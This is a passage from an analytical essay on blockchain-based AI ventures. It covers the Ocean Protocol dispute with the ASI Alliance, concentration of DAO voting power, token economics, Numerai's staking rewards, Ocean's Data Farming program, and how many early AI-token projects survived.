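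Fetch.ai's voting system also makes turnout hard to interpret. Holders stake their tokens with validators, the operators who add blocks to the blockchain. If a holder doesn't vote, the validator's vote applies to their tokens. A validator with 20 million FET staked by 3,000 customers can therefore cast all 20 million without any of those customers voting. Nobody can tell from the totals how many people made a choice, or how much of the stake belonged to Fetch.ai and its founders.

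The result may still have reflected what most holders wanted. AI tokens had risen sharply that spring, and *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), Fetch.ai's announcement of the result, predicted that the combined token would be worth $7.5 billion and rank among the 20 largest cryptocurrencies. But the three proposals were "text proposals", which record a decision without changing any code or moving any tokens, so Fetch.ai's team still had to carry them out.

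Holders had few powers in the new alliance. According to Mayer Brown, a four-person council would lead it: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET as chief executive, and McConaghy and Bruce Pon of Ocean. Adding a member, creating more tokens or changing the council's constitution would need the support of two thirds of the council and a majority of the token votes, followed by ratification by all three foundations. Two thirds of four people means three, so Ocean's two members could together block any of these changes, although Ocean was the only project that had not consulted its holders.

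Mayer Brown also pointed out that the council had no fiduciary duty to token holders, meaning it had no legal obligation to put their interests first. A company's directors do owe such duties, and shareholders can sue if directors ignore them. The three foundations kept their own staff and treasuries and had few obligations to work together. The merger mostly joined the tokens, and it did so without creating a new one, as The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains. Holders of AGIX and OCEAN could swap them for FET at fixed rates, and most exchanges kept calling the merged token FET.

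### Ocean's community wallet

Ocean had created the rest of its tokens in May 2023, the year before the merger. ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, an open letter written after the breakup, quotes Ocean's technical note from the time. Ocean put 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, into a multisig "for community incentives" and another 77.8 million into OceanDAO's own multisig. A multisig is a wallet that several people control together, for example by requiring any four of seven keyholders to approve a payment.

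Ocean then gave up control of the token's smart contract, so the foundation could no longer create more tokens. Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token* still cites this as the point when the community gained "full autonomy" over how to use OCEAN. But the change did not affect the wallets, and a few keyholders could still move more than half of all existing OCEAN.

Ocean had a better safeguard available. The security firm OpenZeppelin audited contracts that would move the community tokens out of the multisig in a single transaction and release them to reward programs over the following years, which would have put the tokens out of the keyholders' reach. But the keyholders converted 661 million OCEAN at once in July 2025, so most of the community tokens had evidently not gone into such contracts, or had not stayed there.

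Accounts agree on the main events that followed. In late June 2025, OceanDAO's assets went to a new Cayman Islands entity called Ocean Expeditions. According to an Ocean post summarized by the ASI Alliance, Pon was the entity's sole director and one of several keyholders. On 1 July, Ocean Expeditions converted the 661 million OCEAN into FET. On 9 October, the Ocean Protocol Foundation announced that it had left the alliance "effective immediately". The Block reports that the foundation wanted independent funding and control over its own token, and that it planned to use profits from spin-off companies to buy back OCEAN and destroy it. Sheikh complained that the decision was unilateral and came without warning.

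The sums are more contested.

| What happened | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of community tokens | 661.2 million OCEAN into 286.5 million FET | The complaint; Ocean also gives 661 million OCEAN |
| Value of that FET | $191 million | Bubblemaps |
| Transfers to the exchange Binance or to a dealer in large private trades, by 14 October | About 270 million FET, worth $120 million | Bubblemaps |
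| Sales | About 263 million FET | The complaint |
| Money raised for the Ocean community | About $22.4 million | Ocean, as the ASI Alliance reports |

Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported the figures from Bubblemaps, a company that traces transfers on blockchains. The first row is the most reliable, because 661.2 million OCEAN converts to exactly the listed amount of FET at the fixed rate of 0.433226. The later rows need more interpretation. Owners who send tokens to an exchange usually plan to sell them, but the blockchain does not record what happens inside the exchange.

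Ocean's $22.4 million is hard to reconcile with the other figures. It works out to less than 9 cents for each of the 263 million FET, but FET was still worth about 26 cents on 21 October, based on a transfer listed on the case page of Bubblemaps (2025). Ocean's total may leave out part of the proceeds, or the plaintiffs may be counting transfers that did not end in a sale.

The conversion also raised a figure that could be read as a measure of support for the merger. When Ocean left, it said that holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN into FET, but the community wallet accounted for more than half of the converted tokens. Other holders converted roughly 64% of theirs, which is still a majority.

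### Fetch Compute v. Pon

On 21 October Sheikh offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify OceanDAO's keyholders and their links to the foundation. He chaired the alliance, but eighteen months after the merger he apparently did not know who controlled half of a partner's tokens. On 24 October the news site Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute, according to a post on the Bubblemaps page, but no settlement followed.

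On 4 November 2025 Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York against the Ocean Protocol Foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, Pon, McConaghy and a third co-founder, Christina Pon. The plaintiffs allege fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract, among other things, according to the summary of the complaint in CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. They want damages and the return of any improper profits.

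The plaintiffs allege that Ocean called OceanDAO "fully decentralized and autonomous" and promised that smart contracts would hand out the community tokens as rewards, when in fact a small group controlled the tokens and sold them for its own benefit. They say this misled the FET and AGIX holders who voted for the merger, because the alliance's joint Vision Paper of April 2024 had described around 700 million OCEAN as reserved for community incentives. Their lawyer, Edward Dartley of K&L Gates, accused the defendants of taking "millions of dollars that should have gone to the community".

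Ocean's foundation called Sheikh's accusations "false, misleading, and libelous" (Okoth, 2025, *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*). It argues that the tokens belong to Ocean Expeditions, which holds them for the community's benefit, and that neither Ocean Expeditions nor OceanDAO signed the merger agreement. Preston Byrne, the foundation's lawyer, told CryptoSlate that the suit seemed "designed for consumption on social media".

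Ocean, for its part, says Fetch.ai still owes 110.9 million FET to the contract that swaps OCEAN for FET. At the fixed rate, that would be enough to convert about 256 million OCEAN, nearly all of the 270 million that holders had not yet converted. Ocean also blames its former partners for the fall in FET's price.

The price history gives each side some support. Okoth says FET fell 92% from its March high, which at 26 cents implies a peak of about $3.25. If Bubblemaps' $191 million reflects the price at the time of the conversion, FET was worth about 67 cents then and had already lost four fifths of its value. Ocean's sales cannot explain that earlier loss. They may well have contributed to the later fall from 67 to 26 cents, since they amounted to more than 10% of all FET in circulation, according to the complaint. But an expert would have trouble separating their effect from that of the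 crash across the whole cryptocurrency market on 10 October, the day after Ocean left, when President Trump threatened new tariffs on China.

Ocean's account is weaker on who authorized the sales. The ASI Alliance, a party to the dispute, asked publicly when OceanDAO had last made a decision by vote, who had chosen the keyholders, and whether any vote had approved the conversion. These are fair questions, and no record of a vote approving the conversion has come to light. Even if Ocean is right about who owned the tokens, a director and a few keyholders made the decisions, which is not how most people would expect a DAO to work. A court could still find that they broke no law, particularly if Ocean's promises were too vague to count as a contract.

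Fetch.ai and SingularityNET could have protected themselves better. Their own Vision Paper stated that at least some of the community tokens were in multisigs, so they could have asked for the keyholders' names and signatures before the merger. Mayer Brown had warned that same month that a few people with the keys to a wallet often control a DAO and often have no duty to follow its votes.

On 25 February 2026 the defendants challenged the court's jurisdiction. According to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, they argued that a Manhattan court had no authority over people based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization. There appears to be no public report of a ruling since. American courts have sometimes treated a DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that people can sue even if it never registered as a company. In 2023, for example, a federal court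 in California entered a judgment against Ooki DAO on that basis.

OCEAN holders no longer have even a nominal vote. In its current documentation, Ocean Protocol describes OCEAN as a token "solely representing the ideals of decentralized AI and data", with no intended use in governance or anything else.

### Who holds the votes in other DAOs

Ocean's dispute was about money that holders did not control. Where token votes do count, a few large holders usually have most of them. In 2022 the research firm Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. The following year, researchers at ETH Zurich studied 21 DAOs and found that in most of them fewer than ten participants could form a majority.

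These counts are imprecise because they are based on blockchain addresses. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address, and one person may own fifty addresses. Concentration also does not show that large holders impose their will. An earlier ETH Zurich study of three well-known DAOs found that the biggest voters rarely overturned what the majority of other voters wanted. Small holders may have agreed with the biggest voters or seen no point in voting against them.

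*Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) describes how disputes are settled on Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events. When bettors disagree about whether something happened, holders of another project's token vote on it. The Wall Street Journal found that a small group of large holders often decided the result. The Bubblemaps page on Ocean shows similar concentration on a smaller scale. Users can give a case more visibility by backing it with tokens, and one of the Ocean case's six backers supplied 83% of the tokens.

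Newer AI projects such as Bittensor, launched in 2021, have not solved this problem. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting prices. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network pays out new tokens according to the scores. Validators with more staked tokens have more influence over the scores. In 2025 Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun analyzed blockchain data from all 64 subnets then active and found that both stakes and rewards were considerably concentrated. They work at FLock.io, which runs a competing network, but the data is public.

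Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets do not exceed. In their tests, the cap increased the number of wallets that had to work together to control a subnet. However, a large holder can get around the cap by spreading tokens over several wallets. To prevent that, the network would have to check who owns each wallet, which most such projects want to avoid.

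In Bittensor, too, power came from more than stakes. The foundation behind the network could halt its transactions, which gave it more control than most voters had. It did so in July 2024, after a thief took about $8 million from users' wallets. This was probably the right decision, and there was no time to hold a vote.

Investors have become openly disappointed with DAOs. According to Weiss, Ali Yahya, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2026 that the past ten years had shown "direct democracy is a bad idea". The term fits DAOs poorly, because one person can have a million votes. Most DAOs were closer to shareholder meetings, but without the laws that protect small shareholders. Jake Brukhman of the investment firm CoinFund replied that governance had turned out to be "almost everywhere else" but on the blockchain, which describes Ocean and Bittensor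 better than Yahya's comment does.

Tally, which made software for running DAO votes, closed in 2026 after more than five years. Hundreds of organizations had governed themselves through it, and more than a million people had visited its site. Its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, said the company had expected thousands of decentralized projects with millions of active members, but these never appeared. He said cryptocurrency had found its customers in payments and speculation instead. He thought governance software could not support a venture-backed business, "at least not yet".

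Tally's closure is evidence of weak demand, but it doesn't prove that token votes cannot work, since a DAO can also use free voting software. Tally had nearly finished preparing a token sale of its own, but Bertram called it off because of the market and, more importantly, because the company was not confident that it could keep its promises to buyers.

### What a fair vote could have changed

A vote on the blockchain cannot retrain an AI model or switch it off unless somebody with access to the computers carries out the decision. Suppose SingularityNET had spread its tokens evenly over 10,000 people, and 9,000 of them voted to stop a seller's AI from giving medical advice. A smart contract could count the votes and cut off the seller's grants, and the foundation could remove the service from its marketplace. But the model would still be on the seller's own server, and the seller could offer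 it somewhere else. Fetch.ai's token holders would have the same difficulty with ASI:One, the company's language model.

Control of a project's treasury gives voters some influence, because developers who depend on grants have a reason to listen to them. That influence is strongest when the developers have no other source of funds. A treasury made up of the project's own tokens is worth less than it appears, since selling a large share of them pushes down the price.

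Users also have power because they can copy open-source code, as Ocean rightly pointed out. If the foundation had ruined its marketplace software, users could have copied the code and run a better version without winning a vote. But they could not have copied the 719 million tokens in the community wallet, so it mattered a great deal who held the keys.

Even if tokens had been distributed fairly, the votes might not have served people who held none. OceanDAO told voters to judge projects by their return on investment, meaning how much growth they would bring to Ocean. This made sense for a grants program, but a holder who wants the token's price to rise may vote for a profitable AI system that harms other people, who have no vote unless they buy tokens. Goertzel had objected to a few companies owning AI. Giving control to token holders would have made the group of owners larger but still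 excluded most of the people AI affects.

Votes do affect what the AI produces at Botto, an "autonomous AI artist" with a DAO. Its art has sold for millions of dollars, according to Weiss. The program makes thousands of images, and members vote each week on a selection of them. The winning image goes to auction, and the votes also influence what the program makes next. This is close to McConaghy's example from 2016, except that people are still involved. Voting works partly because anyone can look at a picture and decide whether they like it. Members of a DAO that ran a credit-scoring model would instead need someone to test it on thousands of applications, and a reason to trust that person's results.

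## Did tokens reward useful work?

Voting rights were a side benefit for most token buyers. SingularityNET's AGI token also had to raise money for development, serve as the marketplace's currency, and reward people who helped the network. An ordinary company would sell shares to investors, take dollars from customers, and pay its contributors wages or fees. Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2018), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, see combining payment and investment in one instrument as an advantage, because a platform's future users can fund it and share in gains that would otherwise go to venture capital firms.

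The difficulty is that investors, customers and contributors want different things from the same token.

| Job | Who depends on it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Buyers who hope to resell | A rising price and few new tokens |
| Paying for services | Customers and sellers | A steady price, and no need to hold tokens for long |
| Rewarding contributors | People who supply data, predictions or computing power | Regular payments that they can sell for a good price |

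The shop that bought photo labels paid 0.5 AGI for each one, or 3.6 cents at AGI's average sale price. If AGI tripled, investors would profit, but a label would cost 10.8 cents until the developer lowered the price in AGI. If the shop expected AGI to keep rising, it would also have a reason to hold its tokens instead of spending them. The marketplace could protect the shop by quoting prices in dollars and converting them at the moment of payment. But then neither side would need to hold AGI for more than a few minutes, and investors would lose much of the demand they were counting on.

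Token rewards push down the token's price because many contributors sell what they earn to pay rent and electricity bills. A project that creates new tokens for contributors dilutes everyone else's holdings, and one that pays from a fixed reserve will eventually run out. The value of the reward also depends on the token market. When AI tokens rallied after the release of ChatGPT, anyone earning them was paid more for the same work.

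### How much trade a payment token needs

Economists have long used the exchange equation to connect the value of a currency with the trade it pays for. For a token, it reads:

M = PQ/V

M is the total dollar value of all the tokens, PQ is the value of the services people buy with them in a year, and V, the velocity, is how many times the average token changes hands in a year. Vitalik Buterin published a version of this argument for application tokens in October 2017, two months before SingularityNET's sale.

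If a project's tokens are worth $100 million and each changes hands 10 times a year (V = 10), people must buy $1 billion of services with them every year. At SingularityNET's average sale price, its one billion tokens were worth $72 million. With the same V, buyers would have had to spend $720 million a year, the price of 20 billion photo labels at 3.6 cents each. A V of 10 is plausible for this marketplace, because if a shop locked its tokens in a 30-day payment channel and the developer sold them at the end, each token could change hands about 12 times a year.

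The equation is true by definition, because total spending has to equal the value of the tokens multiplied by V, the average number of times a token is spent in a year. It can be used to value a token only if people hold the token just to pay for things and V is fairly stable, and neither assumption is safe. If sellers cashed in their tokens a day after receiving them, V would be about 365, and $1 billion of trade a year would support a total token value of only $2.7 million. Speculators lower V by holding tokens for months or years, and they can keep the price high with almost no trade as long as they expect someone else to pay more. The equation is therefore a poor guide to next month's price, but it is more useful for working out how much business a project would need to support its token's value once buyers stopped hoping for a gain.

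Defenders of payment tokens reply, correctly, that staking also lowers V. If holders lock up half of the $100 million and the other half still changes hands ten times a year, the average V is 5, and the token needs only $500 million of trade a year. But stakers want a return, so while staking can support a token that already has customers, it is expensive without them. If stakers expect 10% a year on their $50 million, the project has to find $5 million, which a 1% fee on $500 million of trade would just cover. With a tenth of that trade, the fee would raise $500,000, and the project would probably pay the rest in new tokens, at the expense of holders who do not stake.

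Customers have been slow to come. Allen and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that cryptocurrency still "lacks significant traction in the payments sector", though they thought payments between AI agents might change that.

### What the economic models assume

Economists have found real advantages in platform tokens, but only under conditions that the AI projects met at best in part.

Christian Catalini and Joshua Gans (2018) modeled a founder who promises to accept only the platform's own token as payment. People who want the service then compete for a limited number of tokens. Their bids give the token its value and show the founder how much demand there is before the platform is built. This works only if the founder keeps the promise and the bidders want the service. Howell and colleagues thought that most token buyers were speculators, whose bids show only how many other speculators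 they expect. Catalini and Gans also found that a founder can usually raise less from tokens than from shares, because the token's value depends on demand in a single period, while a share is a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts.

Lin William Cong, Ye Li and Neng Wang studied how a token could help a new marketplace attract its first users. In their model, users must hold tokens to trade, and the platform tends to become more useful over time. Users expect the token's price to rise as the platform improves. This expected gain lowers the cost of holding tokens, so people join earlier, which makes the platform more attractive to others. This is the best economic argument for what SingularityNET and Ocean were trying to do.

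The model's conclusion depends on the platform improving for reasons the model does not explain, and on users knowing that it will. Whether an AI marketplace would improve was the main uncertainty in 2018. The model also assumes that token holders use the platform. In practice, someone who expected the AGI token to rise could buy it on an exchange without ever ordering a photo label, so a rising price did not necessarily bring the marketplace customers.

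Other economists asked whether founders would keep working once they had the money. Jiri Chod and Evgeny Lyandres modeled a token sale as the advance sale of part of a venture's output. Suppose the founders have sold half of all future output and could spend another $1 million to produce services worth $1.5 million. They would pay the whole cost but keep only $750,000 of the revenue, so they would not invest. If they had sold half of the company's shares instead, they would in effect pay half the cost, get half the revenue, and gain $250,000.

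Chod and Lyandres also found an advantage in token sales, which let founders pass some of their risk to many small buyers without giving up control. That advantage may outweigh the lost effort when a venture is very risky and buyers know nearly as much about it as the founders do. AI token sales easily met the first condition but probably not the second. Rodney Garratt and Maarten van Oordt compared tokens with loans and venture capital, and found that a token sale can align founders' interests with those of their backers better or worse than ordinary finance does, depending on the market the startup serves.

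A founder who can sell tokens within days of the ICO is a more obvious problem. Howell and colleagues warned that a quick exit could weaken the incentive to build a successful business. Vesting schedules like SingularityNET's were the usual remedy. In the researchers' sample of 453 tokens, those with vesting schedules for insiders were easier to trade over the following months. This shows that buyers valued the commitment, but it is weak evidence about the products, most of which had not launched at the time of the study.

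### Numerai's payments for predictions

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund that Richard Craib founded in 2015, used its token mainly for rewards. It gives data scientists around the world free stock market data, and they send back predictions. Numerai combines these into its Meta Model and trades on the result. In 2017 it gave a million of its tokens, called Numeraire or NMR, to about 12,000 of the data scientists instead of selling them to the public. It sold about $11 million of NMR to investment firms in 2019, but it has raised much more by selling shares. The fund's clients invest and pay their fees in ordinary money.

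Participants can stake NMR on their own predictions. If the predictions do well, they earn more NMR, and if not, Numerai destroys some or all of the stake. Anyone can take part without staking, but *Staking*, Numerai's guide for participants, explains that unstaked predictions have no weight in the Meta Model.

Staking discourages random guessing. If Numerai paid for good scores and charged nothing for bad ones, someone could open 1,000 accounts, submit random predictions from each, and collect rewards on the 500 or so that got lucky. With stakes, the unlucky accounts lose about as much as the lucky ones win.

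Since 6 November 2026, the reward in the main tournament has depended on two scores that Numerai calculates over 60 days:

Return on the stake = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

NCORR measures how closely the predictions matched how the stocks later performed. NMMC measures how much the predictions added to the Meta Model. The N in both stands for "neutral", which in this kind of finance generally means the fund has removed the effects of common market patterns. A participant can gain at most 200% of the stake and lose at most 100%.

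For example, a data scientist with 64 NMR might stake 1 NMR on each of the 64 rounds open at once. If her model scores 0.01 on NCORR and 0.005 on NMMC in one round, her return is 0.08 + 0.16, or 24%, and she gets back 1.24 NMR. If the scores are -0.01 and -0.005, she gets back 0.76 NMR.

Two thirds of her gain came from adding something the other models lacked. If she had copied their predictions, her NMMC score would have been close to zero. Token-curated registries created the opposite incentive by rewarding voters for agreeing with the majority.

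Numerai keeps adjusting its reward rule to favor predictions its fund can use. It planned to start reducing rewards on 14 November for models with high "churn", whose predictions change a lot from one round to the next. A fund that follows such a model has to trade more often, which raises its costs. A model with an average churn of 0.2 would keep about 54% of its reward.

The new limits can also reward gambling. A model that is equally likely to score +150% and −150% gains 1.5 NMR or loses 1 NMR for each one staked, an average profit of 0.25 NMR. Such extreme scores are probably rare, but the previous rule prevented this profit by capping both gains and losses at 100%.

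Whether staking improves the predictions is harder to say. Numerai (2025) argued that it does because no single model had beaten the stake-weighted average of all models over the previous year. But an average of many predictions usually beats most of the individual ones, even when every model counts equally, because their errors partly cancel out. A comparison of the stake-weighted average with a plain average would be a better test, but Numerai's announcement does not include one.

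### Numerai's record and its money

Numerai's hedge fund lost 17% in 2023 and gained 25% in 2024, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge fund Numerai secures $500m JPMorgan allocation* (2025). Someone who stayed invested for both years gained about 4%, while US Treasury bills paid roughly 10%. The fund was up about another 6% in 2025 when the report appeared, and 2023 had been its only losing year since it began in 2019.

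Other funds have also found it hard to profit from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that AI-driven hedge funds beat others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017 but had no clear advantage afterward.

Large investors still backed Numerai. JPMorgan's asset management arm committed up to $500 million in 2025. That November, Numerai announced that it had sold $30 million of new shares, mostly to university endowments, at a company valuation of $500 million.

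| Date | Money the fund managed |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | $173 million |
| July 2025 | $441 million |
| November 2025 | $550 million |
| July 2026 | About $700 million |
| December 2026 | More than $900 million |

These figures come from the company, the last of them through Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*, which reports that Numerai plans to stop accepting new investors at $1 billion. Regulatory filings support the general trend. Blarkad's *Numerai GP LLC*, a page that collects Numerai's SEC filings, shows the company's reported US holdings growing from $694 million in mid-2025 to $1.22 billion a year later. A fund that bets on some stocks and against others can own more stock than its clients have invested, so these holdings don't measure clients' money, but they do show that Numerai is trading on a large scale.

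Even with real customers, Numerai faced the conflict between investors and contributors. NMR's supply is capped at 11 million tokens, which reassures investors, but it also means Numerai cannot create more to refill the reserve from which it pays its data scientists. In July 2025 it warned that only about 3 million NMR remained. It had already faced a related problem as the total amount staked grew. Numerai's *Announcing new payouts system mini-release* said that the company would scale down both rewards and losses once stakes in the main tournament passed 300,000 NMR. The current rule no longer does this.

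Numerai responded by buying tokens back. By July 2026 it had spent $3.2 million on NMR in three rounds, and the reserve stood at about 3.1 million (Numerai, 2026). Its August 2025 update reported paying out $276,000 worth of NMR in July (Numerai, 2025). If that month was typical, rewards cost about $3.3 million a year, close to the total Numerai spent on the three rounds of buybacks.

A hedge fund of this size can afford that. Numerai calculates its published returns assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% share of profits. On $441 million, the management fee alone would be $4.4 million a year. Numerai has not said where the buyback money came from, and some of it may have come from selling shares. The company now spends ordinary money to get the tokens it pays out, and most data scientists who sell their rewards turn them back into ordinary money.

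Numerai might not need its own token for staking. Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026) announced that participants would be able to stake USDC, a digital coin worth one dollar, from July 2026, although the staking guide still describes only NMR stakes. Staking USDC would protect participants from swings in NMR's price. A data scientist whose good predictions earn 24% in NMR still loses 13% in dollars if NMR's price falls 30%.

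In the announcement, Numerai set lower rewards for stakes in USDC to encourage people to move to NMR. When someone lost a USDC stake, Numerai would use it to buy NMR and then destroy the NMR. Both rules would support the price of NMR without improving the predictions. However, a token gives contributors a share in Numerai's growth if its price rises, and Numerai can send it to anonymous people in many countries.

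### Ocean's Data Farming

Ocean Protocol wanted to reward people for providing "relevant (curated) data". Its 2018 slides compared the plan with Bitcoin, which pays miners for calculations that every computer on the network can check. No computer can check the quality of data in the same way, so Ocean chose sales as a stand-in.

The program, called Data Farming, began in June 2022. Holders locked up OCEAN for up to four years and assigned the locked tokens to datasets they expected to sell well. Each week, Ocean ranked the datasets by the value of their datatoken sales and divided rewards among their backers. Backers of the best-selling dataset got the most, and tokens that publishers assigned to their own datasets counted double. At the program's height, Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming* listed a budget of 300,000 OCEAN a week.

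Sales are a sensible measure of quality when buyers spend their own money on data they want, but on a blockchain a publisher could easily be both seller and buyer. The publisher could offer a worthless file for 10,000 OCEAN, back it with locked tokens, and buy it from a second account. The payment would move between the publisher's own wallets. If Ocean charged a fee of 0.1%, the fake sale would cost 10 OCEAN, and any reward above that would be profit.

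Ocean called this "wash consume", after wash trading, in which traders fake activity by selling to themselves. Ocean Protocol describes two limits on the rewards. One capped them at a yearly return of 125% on the tokens behind a dataset, which would not have stopped the publisher in the example. Ocean introduced the other specifically to counter wash consume, and it tied the rewards to sales and fees. For ordinary datasets, the backers together could earn at most 0.1% of the week's sales. The fake sale could then bring in no more than 10 OCEAN, too little to make a profit.

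The second limit was well designed, but it also removed most of the reward for honest publishers. To earn 100,000 OCEAN in a week, the backers of ordinary datasets would have needed 100 million OCEAN of sales. Ocean could not both pay generously for sales and make fake sales unprofitable unless it knew who the buyers were.

There seems to be no public figure for what share of purchases people made just to earn rewards. Researchers could estimate it by tracing payments between wallets, though they could miss accounts with no visible connection. Similar programs in cryptocurrency lending suggest that the share can be large. In those programs, users who deposited tokens and immediately borrowed them back to collect rewards on both sides accounted for 18% of deposits and 31% of loans.

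In a later part of the program, Ocean did much of this buying itself. Predictoor, which joined Data Farming in November 2023, sold predictions of whether bitcoin, ether and other cryptocurrencies would rise or fall in the next five minutes or hour. People ran bots to make these predictions. Ocean Protocol explains that a "DF buyer" bot bought them to pay out the program's rewards. Those purchases therefore reflected Ocean's budget, not outside demand. The public record does not show how much anyone else bought.

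On 3 May 2024, Ocean stopped rewarding people for backing datasets, but Predictoor rewards continued on a much smaller budget. An earlier version of Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming* lists rewards of 500 USDC a week through 2026, whereas the whole program once paid out OCEAN worth roughly $100,000 a week at 2023 prices. Like Numerai, Ocean had switched at least some of its incentives to a dollar-pegged stablecoin. The current version of *Data Farming* shows no active rewards and lists 3 December 2026 as the end date for Predictoor's, although that may be the planned date rather than the day payments stopped.

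### A customer and an outside measure

Numerai differed from Data Farming in two ways that had little to do with blockchains. Its own fund was a customer for the work, since it traded on the predictions and would lose money if they were bad. Participants also could not fake the measure of quality, because it depended on thousands of stock prices worldwide, which a data scientist with a few hundred tokens at stake could not move.

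| Program | Who bought the work | How the program measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| Numerai | Its own hedge fund, with money from outside investors | Later stock returns |
| Data Farming for datasets | Anyone, possibly including the seller | The value of sales |
| Predictoor | Ocean's bot, and an unknown number of others | Later cryptocurrency prices |

Predictoor shows that reliable scores are not enough if few people want to buy the work. It had an outside measure much like Numerai's, because anyone could check five minutes later whether bitcoin had risen. It could reward accurate bots, but without enough paying customers it still depended on Ocean's budget.

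A venture can have both a customer and a good measure of the work and still fail. Quantopian, a Boston company that invited amateurs to write trading programs, also had a hedge fund and market returns to judge the work by, though it had no token. Its fund did poorly, and the company closed in 2020. Numerai may have done better because it combined thousands of predictions, asked for stakes, or had better data or more luck, but two companies are too few to tell which.

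Numerai's method also suits only some kinds of AI work. It requires a correct answer that arrives soon, costs little to obtain and can't be controlled by the participants. It would work for forecasts of weather or electricity demand, but not for photo labels unless somebody paid people to check them. A lender could score a credit model against later repayments, but it might wait years for the results and would never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

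## How many of the ventures survived, and in what form?

The ventures described so far are probably not typical, because they left enough records to reconstruct their histories. A fairer count would start from lists made before the outcomes were known. Two papers from early 2020 contain such lists.

### The projects on two early lists

Kumar, Finley and colleagues (2020), in *Marketplace for AI Models*, searched Google for AI marketplaces and found 24 that were open or in development. Of the seven they classed as decentralized, only Ocean was fully online. SingularityNET was in beta, four were still in development, and one was an academic prototype.

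The 17 centralized marketplaces were further along, with seven online, but most had little to sell. Kumar and colleagues report that none of the open marketplaces listed more than 24 models. They seem to have overlooked Algorithmia, which is in their table and advertised thousands of algorithms, but the other marketplaces do look small. The most mature marketplaces sold medical models, which may need a regulator's approval in each country. Companies that sold AI models for ordinary money were struggling too, so blockchain was not the only obstacle.

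The second list comes from the paper by Somy and colleagues on training AI models with a blockchain, which cites 13 related projects besides Kaggle. The count below combines those 13 with the seven decentralized marketplaces from the first list, leaving out two academic prototypes, DaiMoN and Droplet. It also includes Neuromation, GraphGrail AI and Alphacat, which Kumar and colleagues classed as centralized but which had sold tokens. Without duplicates, that makes 19 ventures. The last column shows eight others on neither list whose later history is at least partly known.

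| Form in 2026 | From the two lists | Other ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, with its own token | Ocean Protocol | Fetch.ai, Numerai, DeepBrain Chain |
| Operating, after merging its token | SingularityNET | |
| Changed its business or technology | Neuromation, OpenMined | Enigma |
| Dropped its token plan and sold the company | | Snips |
| Closed | DanKu | Botchain, Boon.Tech |
| Unclear | | Cortex |
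| Not traced | Alphacat, ATMatrix, BurstIQ, Computable Labs, Datum, Deepsee.io, Fysical, GraphGrail AI, Neureal, Nomidman, OSA Decentralized, SkyChain, Synapse AI, TensorTask | |

Of the 19 ventures, four are known to survive in some form and one is known to have closed. The other 14 are marked "not traced", which means only that the count lacks a confirmed outcome for them, and some may be doing well. The survival rate could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 95%. The lists also leave out most projects that had disappeared by 2020, because a web search mainly finds live sites. The table shows that ventures survived in very different forms, but it cannot show how many survived.

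### Businesses that moved on from blockchain

Neuromation, an Estonian startup, planned a marketplace for AI models, computing power and synthetic data (computer-generated examples for training AI). FinSMEs reported that it sold 60 million Neurotokens (NTK) for $50 million, or about 83 cents each, to buyers in 89 countries. A partner's press release on Unlock Blockchain (2018) gave a total of over $70 million. The figures may differ because buyers paid in cryptocurrencies, so the dollar total depended on when the payments were converted.

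Neuromation built a platform that offered businesses software and processors for developing AI, and had renamed it Neu.ro by early 2020. Finding a use for its token, NTK, was harder. The company reported on Telegram that it had begun testing NTK payments with regional cloud providers in late 2020. In May 2021 its chairman expected its platforms to "begin to generate native demand for the NTK token". Holders could also exchange NTK for services such as data labeling, but in 2022 they had to fill in a form to do so.

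Around December 2021, Neuromation said in *NTK to migrate to a new chain* that "fee paying clients" were starting to use its computers in Iceland. It said moving tokens on Ethereum could cost $200, too much for someone with $1,000 worth, so it planned to move NTK to a cheaper blockchain. It expected the move to be fully under way in the first quarter of 2022, but in November 2026 CoinMarketCap's *Neurotoken price* still described NTK as an Ethereum token.

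Neuromation's business seems to have continued as Apolo, the name that now appears in previews of old Neu.ro links on Neuromation's Telegram channel. Constantine Goltsev, a co-founder of Apolo and its chief technology officer, was Neuromation's chairman at the time of the token sale, according to Ukraine Digital News. Apolo sells AI systems to mid-sized companies in data centers, metals, construction and energy. It is unclear whether Apolo has any obligation to accept NTK.

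OpenMined began in 2017 with a plan to train AI models on people's own devices, so that their data would never leave those devices. A smart contract on Ethereum would hold the payment for each training job. The group later dropped the blockchain and became a nonprofit best known for PySyft, free software for analyzing data without seeing it. By 2022 it was working with Twitter on ways for outside researchers to audit the company's algorithms without access to users' private data.

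This is close to what Ocean had tried to sell as compute-to-data, but OpenMined's version did not need a payment system, because a company that agrees to an audit is not trying to charge for each request to use its data. The privacy technology was still useful after the project removed the market.

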